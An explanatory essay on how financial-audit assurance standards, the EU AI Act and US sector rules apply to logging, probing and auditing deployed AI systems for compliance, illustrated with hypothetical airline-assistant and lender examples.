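In financial audits, ISA 315, the standard on identifying risks, distinguishes *occurrence* (the recorded events happened) from *completeness* (all events that should have been recorded were recorded). An auditor tests occurrence by checking entries in the assistant's log against the processor's list, and completeness by checking entries in the list against the log. A sample drawn from the log cannot test completeness, however large it is, because it cannot include unrecorded charges. ISA 530, the standard on audit sampling, requires every item in the population to have a chance of selection.

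Auditors and engineers can misunderstand each other when they use the word "integrity". *Proposed ISA 315 (Revised), Identifying and Assessing the Risks of Material Misstatement* (Bahlmann and Minnaar, 2019), a draft of the current ISA 315, defines the integrity of information as its completeness, accuracy and validity. An engineer who offers a valid hash chain as proof of log integrity has shown only that nobody altered the entries.

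Losing a record can create what the IAASB calls a *scope limitation*. If the web server has lost an hour of its button log, the practitioner can look for other evidence, for example by asking the customers whom the assistant charged during that hour. If the practitioner finds nothing adequate and the gap could matter, they must qualify the conclusion, decline to give one, or withdraw. ISA 530 is stricter about individual items in a financial audit. If the auditor selects an item, such as one of these charges, and can neither test it nor find a suitable alternative test, the auditor must count it as an error, whereas Zhao and colleagues would call the charge undecidable.

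### When does an error matter?

A misstatement is *material* if it could reasonably influence the decisions of the intended users. One unconfirmed charge among 12,400 contradicts a claim about every charge. A practitioner might still conclude that the airline's statement is correct "in all material respects", because the card processor would make the same decision either way.

Besides the amount of money, the IAASB's considerations include the number of people affected, whether someone acted intentionally, and whether the error affects compliance with the law. A single charge that airline staff had tried to hide could therefore be material. Small errors can add up, so the practitioner keeps a running list of all uncorrected misstatements except the clearly trivial ones.

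Two examples in the standard apply directly to compliance monitoring. In one, an organisation has complied with nine provisions of a law and broken a tenth, and the practitioner has to judge whether it complied with the law as a whole. That judgement depends more on the importance of the broken provision than on the count. A lender that met nine rules about paperwork but failed the one about approval rates would be unlikely to get a clean conclusion. In the other example, the criteria permit a 10% error rate and a test finds 9%. The practitioner may need to do more work, because the true rate could be over the limit. The same caution would apply to a lender whose approval-rate ratio was 0.81 in a sample.

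### Reasonable and limited assurance

In a *reasonable assurance* engagement, the practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then concludes positively that the airline's statement is correct in all material respects. In a *limited assurance* engagement, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk, and concludes only that nothing has come to their attention to suggest a material misstatement. The materiality threshold is the same in both.

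The statement "The monitor raised no alerts in November" falls well short of limited assurance, though it sounds similar. Even limited assurance requires the practitioner to plan procedures that provide a meaningful level of confidence and to investigate any sign of a material misstatement. The absence of alerts provides little confidence if nobody has measured how many violations the checker misses.

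The IAASB also prohibits practitioners from switching to limited assurance on the grounds that they cannot find enough evidence for reasonable assurance. They may not report by a symbol alone either, so a green badge on the airline's website would need an accompanying written report that readers can easily find.

### Precedents in computer auditing

Passive logging resembles an older technique, the *embedded audit module*. This is code inside the client's accounting software that copies selected transactions to a file for the auditors to review. For example, it might copy every payment above $10,000 to a new supplier.

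Lin, Lin and Liang, in *An Analysis of Using State of the Art Technologies to Implement* (2010), compared such modules with *interceptors*, which wrap the software from outside and capture its inputs and outputs. Their example was a multinational company that takes orders, ships goods and sends invoices. They judged interceptors the better technique, although neither met all of their technical requirements. The best place for an interceptor was in the *middleware*, the software that carries messages between applications.

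Their requirements also suit monitors of AI agents. Auditors should be able to change the audit rules without telling the client's IT staff, and a fault in the audit software should not disrupt the client's business. A recorder built into an agent's harness is the modern counterpart of the embedded module, while a separate gateway for tool calls is closer to an interceptor.

Active probing resembles the *integrated test facility*, which Sies, in *A Manager's Guide for Monitoring Data Integrity in Financial Systems* (1996), describes in an appendix. The procedure, in outline, is:

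1. Create a fictitious entity, such as a store or dealer, inside the live system.
2. Work out the correct result of each test transaction in advance.
3. Enter the test transactions through the normal input process, alongside real ones.
4. Trace them through the system and compare the results with the expected ones.
5. Keep the test data out of the real records and reports.

The airline could create a fictitious travel agency whose invented customers book through the ordinary chat window.

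Most of the hazards concern the last step. Sies warns that test data can end up in final reports, accounting records or other applications. For example, a test booking might earn points in the airline's loyalty programme or add a meal to a catering order. The safeguards include a unique code on every test record, a separate database for test results, and access limited to authorised staff. Without these safeguards, someone has to delete the test data and correct the totals by hand.

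The best time to build the facility is during system design. Sies notes that adding one later can require almost an entire redesign, but describes a simpler method by Lainhart and Snyder, which adds one piece of code to separate test transactions from live ones and another to merge them again.

An auditor can instead run test data through a separate copy of the program. This cannot damage live records, so it allows riskier tests, such as a thousand bookings on a full flight. But the auditor then has to show that the live system has the same model, instructions, tools and data. Testing in production removes most of the doubt about whether the results apply to the live system, but it has the hazards described above.

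In a payroll program, the identifying code normally affects only where the results go. But a language model might reply differently to a customer account named "Test Agency 99", so the code has to stay out of its input. The airline should also check where test bookings leave the live path. If the software diverts them before they reach the payment service, the test does not cover that service.

### Testing controls and testing outcomes

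A *control* is a procedure for preventing or detecting errors. One of the airline's controls might be a reviewer's daily check of the monitor's alerts. An auditor could test this control by picking 40 alerts from November and checking whether a reviewer dealt with each within a day. To test outcomes, the auditor would match charges with button presses.

The two kinds of test can give different results. If the reviewer was ill for a week and nobody read the alerts, the control failed, even if the assistant made no improper charges. If the payment software accepts any earlier confirmation in the conversation, even after the price has risen, the control can work as designed and still let improper charges through.

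For reasonable assurance, the IAASB requires tests of controls when the practitioner is relying on the controls or when other procedures cannot provide enough evidence. The second condition applies to many logs. If an event leaves no independent record, the practitioner cannot establish that the log is complete by reading it, and needs evidence that the recording worked throughout the period.

The IAASB observes that it is generally harder to obtain assurance about a period than about a point in time. US accountants issue SOC 2 reports on companies that provide services to other companies, under standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they operated effectively over a period, often six to twelve months. Conclusions about a process normally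 extend only to the end of the period, with no opinion on whether the process will keep working.

A lender that buys credit scores might ask the vendor for a SOC 2 report. A Type 2 report for January to June would not cover a model that the vendor installed in July. SOC 2 concerns security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, so even for the months it covers, a clean report would not show that the lender's approval rates met the four-fifths threshold.

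### Who monitors, who audits and what each can conclude

Sies argues that managers should be able to find and correct problems as they occur, without waiting for auditors to report them. He proposes building a monitoring module into the accounting system to list unusual transactions, gaps in numbering and possible duplicates. Auditors would run their own software on the same database. The IAASB likewise holds that an outside practitioner's report does not replace the organisation's own checks.

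Internal auditors work for the organisation whose controls they evaluate. An outside practitioner may use their work after assessing their objectivity, competence and methods, and whether the work is adequate for the purpose. Internal auditors who report to the head of the booking-assistant project would have difficulty showing that they are objective.

Outside practitioners must be independent of the organisation. Lin and colleagues note that the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 prohibits external auditors from providing information-system tools to clients they audit. A firm that built the airline's checker and then assessed the airline's monitoring would be judging its own product.

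An accounting firm may also need a machine-learning specialist. The firm must evaluate the specialist's competence and objectivity, and it keeps sole responsibility for the conclusion. The IAASB's (2026) amendments on using outside experts apply to assurance engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

The table combines these roles with the levels of access that Vadlamani and colleagues describe as typical.

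| Who | Typical access | What they can conclude | What they usually cannot conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | Everything, including live logs and settings | Whether a particular charge broke the policy, and often why | Anything that outsiders would accept as independent |
| Internal auditors | Everything | Whether the monitoring and the handling of alerts work | Anything that outsiders would accept as fully independent |
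| Outside practitioners | Documents, selected records and tests under controlled conditions | Whether the organisation's statement is materially correct for a stated period | Whether the system will comply after that period |
| Regulators | Documents and logs, sometimes the model | Whether the organisation broke a rule the regulator enforces | Whether violations occurred that left no record |
| Researchers and civil-society groups | Inputs and outputs | That the system can break a rule, and how it treats matched inputs | The violation rate among real customers |
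| Users | Their own conversations or decisions | What happened to them | How often it happens to others |

### Following one alert

In a hypothetical example, the airline's monitor flags a conversation on 30 November in which the customer confirmed a $400 upgrade, the price rose to $430, and the assistant charged $430.

**Triage.** A reviewer checks that the conversation is not one of the airline's own tests and reads the events that triggered the alert. The fault could be affecting other customers, so she deals with it before the rest of her queue. Human agents take payments for upgrades until the airline knows the cause.

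The card processor's list contains the $430 charge. The web server's button log, which is complete for that day, contains a press for $400 and none for $430, so the reviewer records a violation.

**Severity.** The customer paid $30 more than she had agreed to. The reviewer then searches all 12,400 charges for the month and finds 24 with the same fault, totaling $610 in excess charges. The payment software had checked for a confirmation but had not compared the amounts. Although the sum is small, the airline rates the problem as serious because the fault would have continued and charging people without their consent may be illegal.

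The airline offers the 24 customers a refund of the difference or a cancellation. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that problems in deployed models need quick corrections, which rules out retraining the whole model. Here, the engineers can leave the model unchanged and make the payment software compare each charge with the latest confirmation. They then run probes in which the price rises after the customer confirms, to test the fix, and others in which the price stays the same, to check that proper payments still go through.

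The airline records the alert, the evidence, the cause, the correction and the new test results. Refunds do not make its original statement about November true, so it has to disclose the 24 charges. If the practitioner considers them material, the IAASB allows a qualified or adverse conclusion about the charges themselves. A qualified conclusion would read "except for these charges, the airline complied". If the engagement terms specifically require a conclusion about the airline's statement, and that statement describes the problem properly, the practitioner gives an unqualified conclusion and draws attention to the disclosure. A reader who sees only the word "unqualified" could miss that the airline broke its policy 24 times.

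### Where the comparison with auditing fails

The integrated test facility relies on results calculated in advance. A payroll program will calculate the same pay each time it receives the same timesheet, and a lender's scoring software may be just as predictable, but the booking assistant might comply 99 times and fail once. An auditor can reduce this difficulty by specifying the action instead of the wording ("no charge appears") and repeating the test, but the result is then an estimated rate instead of a simple pass.

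Variation also affects the criteria, because two practitioners who used different model judges to apply "discloses no identifying information" might reach different verdicts on the same conversations. The rule would then fail the IAASB's requirement that criteria produce reasonably consistent results. To prevent this, the practitioners would have to agree on the guideline beforehand and measure how well each judge's verdicts match human verdicts.

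A credit score, unlike an invoice total, can't be checked against a known correct answer. Auditors already face this problem in company accounts, which are full of estimates, such as the losses a bank expects on its loans. They examine the method, data and assumptions behind these estimates under a separate standard, ISA 540. The IAASB began a survey in February 2026 on how that standard works in practice, according to ISCA's *International News* (2026), a page from Singapore's institute of accountants. The comparison is limited because a bank eventually learns which of its loans went bad, but a lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

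Frequent model changes can also make earlier evidence out of date. The IAASB allows practitioners to use evidence from an earlier engagement only after they have determined whether relevant changes have occurred since. For software that the airline runs itself, practitioners can inspect the record of changes and check who has permission to make them. But the supplier of a language model may change it without notice, so the practitioner would need a signed statement from the supplier or a statistical test for changes. If the model changed on 12 November, the practitioner might have to assess the parts of the month before and after the change separately.

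The most serious difficulty is that the criteria are unsettled. The IAASB presumes that criteria set by law are suitable unless there are signs to the contrary, but an organisation may also write its own as long as the result does not mislead the intended users. A lender that fails the four-fifths check might still pass a comparison restricted to loans of the same size. It could commission a report on that comparison alone, and the auditor could honestly issue a clean conclusion.

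The standard provides some protection against this. The report must identify the criteria and warn readers if those criteria serve a special purpose. The practitioner also considers who chose the criteria, and an engagement is more likely to have a rational purpose if the intended users helped choose them. A hurried reader could still take the report as proof that the lender is fair in general, even though auditing offers no method for deciding which definition of fairness is right.

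### Continuous auditing as a reply

Traditional audits take place every six to twelve months, so systems can change between audits and problems can go unnoticed for long periods. *Continuous auditing* addresses this by testing transactions as they occur or soon afterwards. *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, applies the idea to machine learning.

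The Fraunhofer process starts by identifying the system's risks and turning them into measurable quality requirements. Software then collects evidence throughout development and use, including datasets, model parameters, performance figures and robustness measurements, and passes it to outside assessors through a common interface. The assessors report to a governing authority, which decides whether to issue or revoke a certificate.

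A certificate that the authority can revoke suits a changing system better than an annual report does. If the lender's approval-rate ratio fell to 0.70 in March, the authority could revoke the certificate that month. The assessors are independent, but their evidence comes from the provider's own systems, so they would still need an outside record to detect omissions. Frequent assessment also requires statistical tests that stay valid when the data are checked repeatedly, and somebody still has to choose the criteria. Fraunhofer FOKUS describes the process but gives no trial results, so its practical value is unproven.

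Experience with continuous auditing of financial systems suggests that adoption may be slow. Lin and colleagues collected surveys with very different results. In one by PwC, 81% of 396 companies were using or developing a continuous auditing system. In another, 36% of audit executives at large companies had introduced one. In a 2006 PwC survey, only 3% of the organisations that had adopted continuous auditing had fully automated the process. Lin and colleagues suspect that many of these systems were continuous "in name only". They blame incompatible data formats, cost, doubts about reliability and the difficulty of keeping auditors independent. The surveys are about twenty years old, but an airline combining logs from its assistant, its web server and a card processor faces the same problem with formats.

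Auditing standards are also unlikely to specify a procedure for AI systems. In August 2026, the IAASB published draft changes to three of its standards for financial audits, including the one on audit evidence. *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) contains a new definition of audit evidence for a digital environment and guidance on using technology, but the board deliberately chose general principles over rules for particular technologies. Comments are due by 15 December 2026. If the final text follows the same approach, auditors will have to judge for themselves how many probes or logged conversations are enough.

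## Legal duties and practice in regulated sectors

Assurance standards govern how an accountant checks a statement about a system. The law of an organisation's sector determines whether the organisation has to monitor that system.

The broadest such law is the EU's AI Act of 2024, and most of its duties concern *high-risk* systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including judging people's creditworthiness and filtering job applications. AI can also count as high-risk under the product laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices. An airline's booking assistant would normally fall under neither annex, but a lender's scoring model would fall under Annex III if the lender operated in the EU.

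Under the Act, a *provider* is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into use under its own name. An organisation that uses the system is a *deployer*. A lender that builds its own model is both, while one that buys scores from a vendor is usually only a deployer.

### What the AI Act requires

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, as published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring, and to deployers' monitoring of the system's operation.

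The article lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. The required fields are the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. A log with only these fields would help a reviewer find false matches but not missed matches, because it would not contain the faces that matched nobody.

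**Retention.** Providers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, a law firm's copy of the Act's text. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* contains the same rule for deployers. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance keep the logs with the documentation those rules require.

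Six months of records would be too little for many of the checks a lender needs. A borrower may default in the third year of a loan, and a group that submits 60 applications a quarter would never have more than about 120 on file.

**Monitoring by deployers.** Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions for use. If they have reason to think using it as instructed may present a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. Financial institutions meet the monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules in financial services law, so the Act adds little detail about what a bank must monitor.

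*Article 72* (AI Act Service Desk) requires providers to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. This *post-market monitoring* must follow a written plan and be proportionate to the system's risks. It is meant to help providers improve their systems and correct problems in time, according to *Recital 155* (AI Act Service Desk).

The data must allow the provider to evaluate whether the system still complies with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on data quality, human oversight and accuracy. These requirements do not include a lender's four-fifths threshold, so a provider could carry out its monitoring plan in full without checking that ratio, unless the plan or another law required it.

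### When the duties begin

In July 2026, the EU postponed many of the AI Act's rules. Under the amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain Articles 12, 19 and 26, now start on two different dates. The Annex III uses, such as credit scoring, come first, on 2 December 2027. Products under Annex I, such as medical devices, follow on 2 August 2028.

Article 72 is in Chapter IX, which the postponement does not mention, so it seems to have begun to apply with most of the Act on 2 August 2026. It has little practical effect yet, because it covers only high-risk systems, and the EU postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance with a template for the monitoring plan, which could leave providers of Annex III systems only three months to use it.

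Many existing systems may be exempt from these duties for longer. The Act will apply to a high-risk system already in use on the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. If a private lender introduces a scoring model in November 2027 and never changes its design significantly, the logging and monitoring duties may never apply to that model. The lender would have a reason to keep an old model, and a regulator would need a reliable record of changes to know whether the model was still exempt.

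### What the Act leaves open

Article 12 does not specify which records are needed to check a particular claim. For example, the lender might claim that it gives every refused applicant the true reasons for the decision. Checking this requires a record of the factors that lowered each refused applicant's score and a copy of the letter the lender sent. The lender could serve the article's general purposes by logging each application, score and decision, but those logs would include neither the factors nor the letter.

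Technical standards may fill part of this gap. *prEN 18229-1*, a draft European standard, has sections on how to identify the events to log, how to keep reassessing that choice, and which events support post-market monitoring. But Zhao and colleagues reviewed several current drafts from other bodies and found that they specify what a system should record or enable, not which records would settle a particular claim. One of them, an internet standards draft on permissions for AI agents, lists seven minimum fields for an audit record, including the requested action but not details such as the recipient. If the airline recorded only those fields, its log might show that the assistant had requested a charge but not the amount.

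The Act also doesn't settle whether providers must probe their systems after release. None of the four articles mentions test inputs. Article 72 requires active collection of data, but the data may come from deployers or "other sources", so reading logs could count as active collection. I think probing may still be necessary for some requirements, because the data must be good enough to evaluate compliance and logs cover only what users happened to do. But this does not create a general duty to probe, especially since the monitoring only has to be proportionate.

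Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff to turn the Act's requirements into a checklist for hiring software. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, they report that the Act offers limited operational guidance. They also found that a provider building on another company's language model may be unable to get the technical information it needs from that company, even though the provider is responsible for the finished system's compliance.

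The Act requires the two companies to specify the necessary information, technical access and assistance in a written agreement. A careful provider could use this agreement to demand notice of every model update. The amended Act makes breaches of this duty punishable by fines.

### Three regulated sectors

US bank supervision, US medical-device law and a New York City law on hiring tools each require some form of checking, but they differ in what must be checked and who sees the results.

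| | Bank models and lending (US) | AI medical devices (US) | Hiring tools (New York City) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Records** | A list of models, validation reports, loan applications and reasons for refusals | Complaints, and reports of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions | Past selection decisions or scores, with candidates' sex, race and ethnicity where known |
| **Tests** | Whether the model is sound, whether its predictions come true, and whether groups fare differently | Performance before sale, and the effect of later changes | Selection or scoring rates for each group |
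| **Tester** | People independent of the model's developers, and government examiners | The manufacturer | An independent auditor |
| **Frequency** | Ongoing monitoring and a review at least once a year for bank models, but no fixed federal interval for fair-lending tests | Mostly when a problem or a planned change occurs | Within the year before use |
| **Who sees the results** | Managers and examiners | The regulator, with many event reports also public | Anyone, through a published summary |

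**Banks and lenders.** In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7, which became the usual template for banks. It divided model validation into three parts: judging whether the design is sound, monitoring the model in use, and comparing its predictions with actual outcomes. Supervisors can revise such guidance without a new law, so a bank that claims to follow it should name the version.

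These rules mainly address whether a model works, but fair-lending law covers whom it harms. Regulation B requires lenders to keep most consumer applications and related records for 25 months, but outside mortgages it generally forbids them to ask applicants about their race or ethnicity. Many lenders therefore estimate these from each applicant's surname and address.

Errors in these estimates can hide a violation. The hypothetical lender approves 60% of group A and 42% of group B, a ratio of 0.70. If a fifth of the people in each estimated group really belong to the other group, and the errors are unrelated to the decisions, the measured approval rates would be 56.4% and 45.6%. The ratio would then be 0.81, and the lender would appear to meet the four-fifths threshold.

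Regulation B also treats passive logging and active probing differently. A lender that voluntarily runs a *self-test*, for example by sending in matched testers, can generally withhold the results from regulators and plaintiffs if it corrects any likely violation. This privilege covers only tests that create information not already in the lender's files, so a statistical analysis of past loans does not qualify. Lenders therefore have a legal reason to prefer probes, although probes cannot measure approval rates among real applicants. A lender also loses the privilege if it publishes the results or relies on them in its defence, so a self-test is hard to use as public evidence of compliance.

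**Medical devices.** A manufacturer must generally report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days of learning that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to do so if it happened again. The deadline is five working days if the manufacturer has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm.

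This reporting system depends on somebody noticing a problem. If software that reads scans misses a tumour, the radiologist may miss it too, and the cancer may appear two years later without anyone connecting it to the software. The reports also do not show how often the software was used, so a count of malfunctions cannot give a violation rate.

The FDA has a more developed approach to model changes. A manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* describing the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one, and what risks they could bring. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. An airline could similarly agree with its model supplier beforehand on which updates are allowed and which probes the updated assistant must pass.

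EU law relies less on individual events. Manufacturers of higher-risk devices must write periodic safety reports, every year for the two highest classes and at least every two years for the class below. Article 72 of the AI Act lets these manufacturers add the Act's monitoring requirements to their existing monitoring systems, provided that protection remains equivalent.

**Hiring tools.** New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, applies to software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring and promotion. Before using such a tool, an employer must have an independent bias audit from the past year, publish a summary of it, and notify candidates. The auditor calculates an *impact ratio* for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. This ratio compares selection rates as the four-fifths check does.

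If the tool gives scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the overall median. This comparison can miss a disparity at the cutoff the employer uses. An employer that interviews only the top 5% of scorers could interview almost no women even if equal shares of men and women score above the median.

The law sets no passing ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool. An audit may also combine data from several employers, or use test data if there are too few historical records. In those cases, the published ratio may be a poor measure of the tool's effect on one employer's applicants.

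Reviews have found few published audits. In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. Employers decide for themselves whether their software influences decisions enough to fall under the law, so an outsider cannot tell whether each of the 373 employers without a report broke the law, uses no such tool, or judged its tool to be exempt.

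The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city agency responsible for enforcement had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The agency relied mainly on complaints and had received only two about automated hiring tools in two years. A rejected candidate is unlikely to recognise a violation, so the shortage of complaints was weak evidence of compliance.

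### How many organisations monitor their systems?

*Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 91 practitioners in 11 countries, 77% of whom said they monitored machine-learning systems in production. Automated monitoring was the most common method (47% of all respondents), followed by manual monitoring (19%) and reliance on user feedback (9%).

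The researchers recruited 63 respondents through social media and direct messages and the other 28 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, so the sample was not random. Over a third lived in Pakistan, and two-thirds worked in teams of at most ten people. People interested in monitoring may have been more likely to reply, and even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points.

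The survey also counted people rather than systems, so someone who monitors one model and ignores nine others could truthfully answer yes. This may explain why an earlier survey of 188 practitioners, which Naveed and colleagues cite, found that most models in production go unmonitored.

Above all, the 77% does not measure compliance monitoring, because respondents mostly tracked accuracy, response times, computing resources and changes in the data. Few reported monitoring fairness. The survey's summary of what they monitored has eight categories, including security and cost, but none for compliance with law or policy. When asked about their priorities, respondents chose regulatory compliance half as often as model performance (6% of choices against 12%).

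There is less evidence about organisations' own rules. Rao and colleagues list the "minimal tracking" of terms-of-service violations as a gap. They rely on a workshop remark about models that others have adapted to produce child sexual abuse material, and on a paper that found little public information on how developers respond to policy violations or whether users can appeal. These sources make the gap plausible but do not show how common it is among organisations.

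Workshop participants also said that monitoring can be expensive, and one said that they have no incentive to pay for it as an extra feature without customers' support. A legal duty could change this, but the New York experience suggests that the duty also needs an enforcer who looks for violations.

### Detailed logs and personal data

Complete records are useful for monitoring because nobody knows which detail a later check will need. But the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to limit personal data to what their purpose needs and to delete it when that need ends. The AI Act leaves these rules in force, and its six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless data protection law provides otherwise. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists the guidance that the Commission plans to publish, including joint guidelines with the European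 Data Protection Board on how the two laws fit together.

The conflict is sharpest for bias checks, because a lender cannot compare approval rates by ethnicity without data on ethnicity. The amended AI Act allows providers and deployers to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only when strictly necessary and when other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must restrict access to the data, and must delete it once they correct the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

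Another condition is that no other party may receive or access the sensitive data. Read literally, this would stop an outside auditor from recalculating the approval-rate ratio from individual records. The auditor might have to rely on the lender's totals or supply a program for the lender to run. Deleting the data would also prevent a second auditor from repeating the check later.

Organisations can reduce the privacy risk of a log in three main ways, and each makes monitoring harder.

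**Redaction** removes or replaces identifying details. If the airline deletes customers' names and card numbers, it may no longer be able to match a charge in its log to the card processor's list. It can instead replace each card number with a code, always using the same code for a given card, and store the key separately. The log would then be pseudonymous rather than anonymous, so the GDPR would still apply.

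Redaction can also destroy the evidence of a violation. Suppose the assistant reveals one passenger's passport number to another, and the software removes all passport numbers before storing the conversation. A checker that reads the stored log will miss the disclosure. The airline would have to check for such disclosures before redacting the conversation and store the verdict, but nobody could later verify that verdict from the redacted text.

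Redaction also misses some sensitive content. Rao and colleagues cite research on chatbot conversations which found that software for detecting personal information mostly missed sensitive content in sexually explicit stories. A redacted log can therefore be less useful to the monitor and still cause harm if it leaks.

**Aggregation** keeps totals and deletes the individual records. The lender needs only four numbers (3,600 approvals out of 6,000 and 1,680 out of 4,000) to calculate its ratio of 0.70. To run the betting test, it could update the sceptic's wealth after each pair of decisions and then delete both records. The test could run for years this way, even for a small group.

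But the lender can use the totals only for comparisons it planned in advance. If a regulator later asks whether loan size explains the gap, the lender can't answer unless it also kept totals for each loan size. It also can't tell from totals which applicants it should compensate.

Keeping more detailed totals brings back the privacy problem. Suppose the lender stores separate counts of approvals and refusals for each of four loan sizes in each of twelve months. The small group's 240 applications a year would be spread over 96 cells, an average of 2.5 applications per cell. Someone who knew when a member of that group had applied, and for how much, might be able to work out the decision.

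**Restricted access** keeps the full log but limits who can read it. This preserves the most evidence, although a breach would expose all of it. The main drawback for the monitor is the time spent approving access. If a checker flags about 300 conversations a day and a privacy officer spends five minutes approving access to each, the approvals would take 25 hours of work per day. The airline could instead let reviewers read any flagged conversation and record every access, so that someone can check for misuse afterwards.

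Checkers can also run inside the restricted store and release only their verdicts, which works well for fixed predicates. If the checker is a model judge, people still have to read some conversations, including a random sample of unflagged ones. Most unflagged conversations have nothing wrong in them, so reading them is hard to justify to the customers concerned.

Deletion raises a technical problem as well, because removing an entry from an ordinary hash chain looks like tampering. The lender can avoid this by chaining a hash of each entry instead of the entry itself:

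cⱼ = H(sⱼ ‖ eⱼ)

hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁ ‖ cⱼ)

Here eⱼ is the entry and sⱼ is a random number that the lender stores beside it. When the retention period ends, the lender deletes both and keeps cⱼ. An auditor can still verify the chain and see that an entry existed and where it stood in the sequence, but not what it contained. The random number prevents anyone from recovering a short entry by hashing every likely value until one matches. After the deletion, any claim that depends on that entry can no longer be settled, unless someone checked it beforehand and kept a verdict that others have reason to trust.
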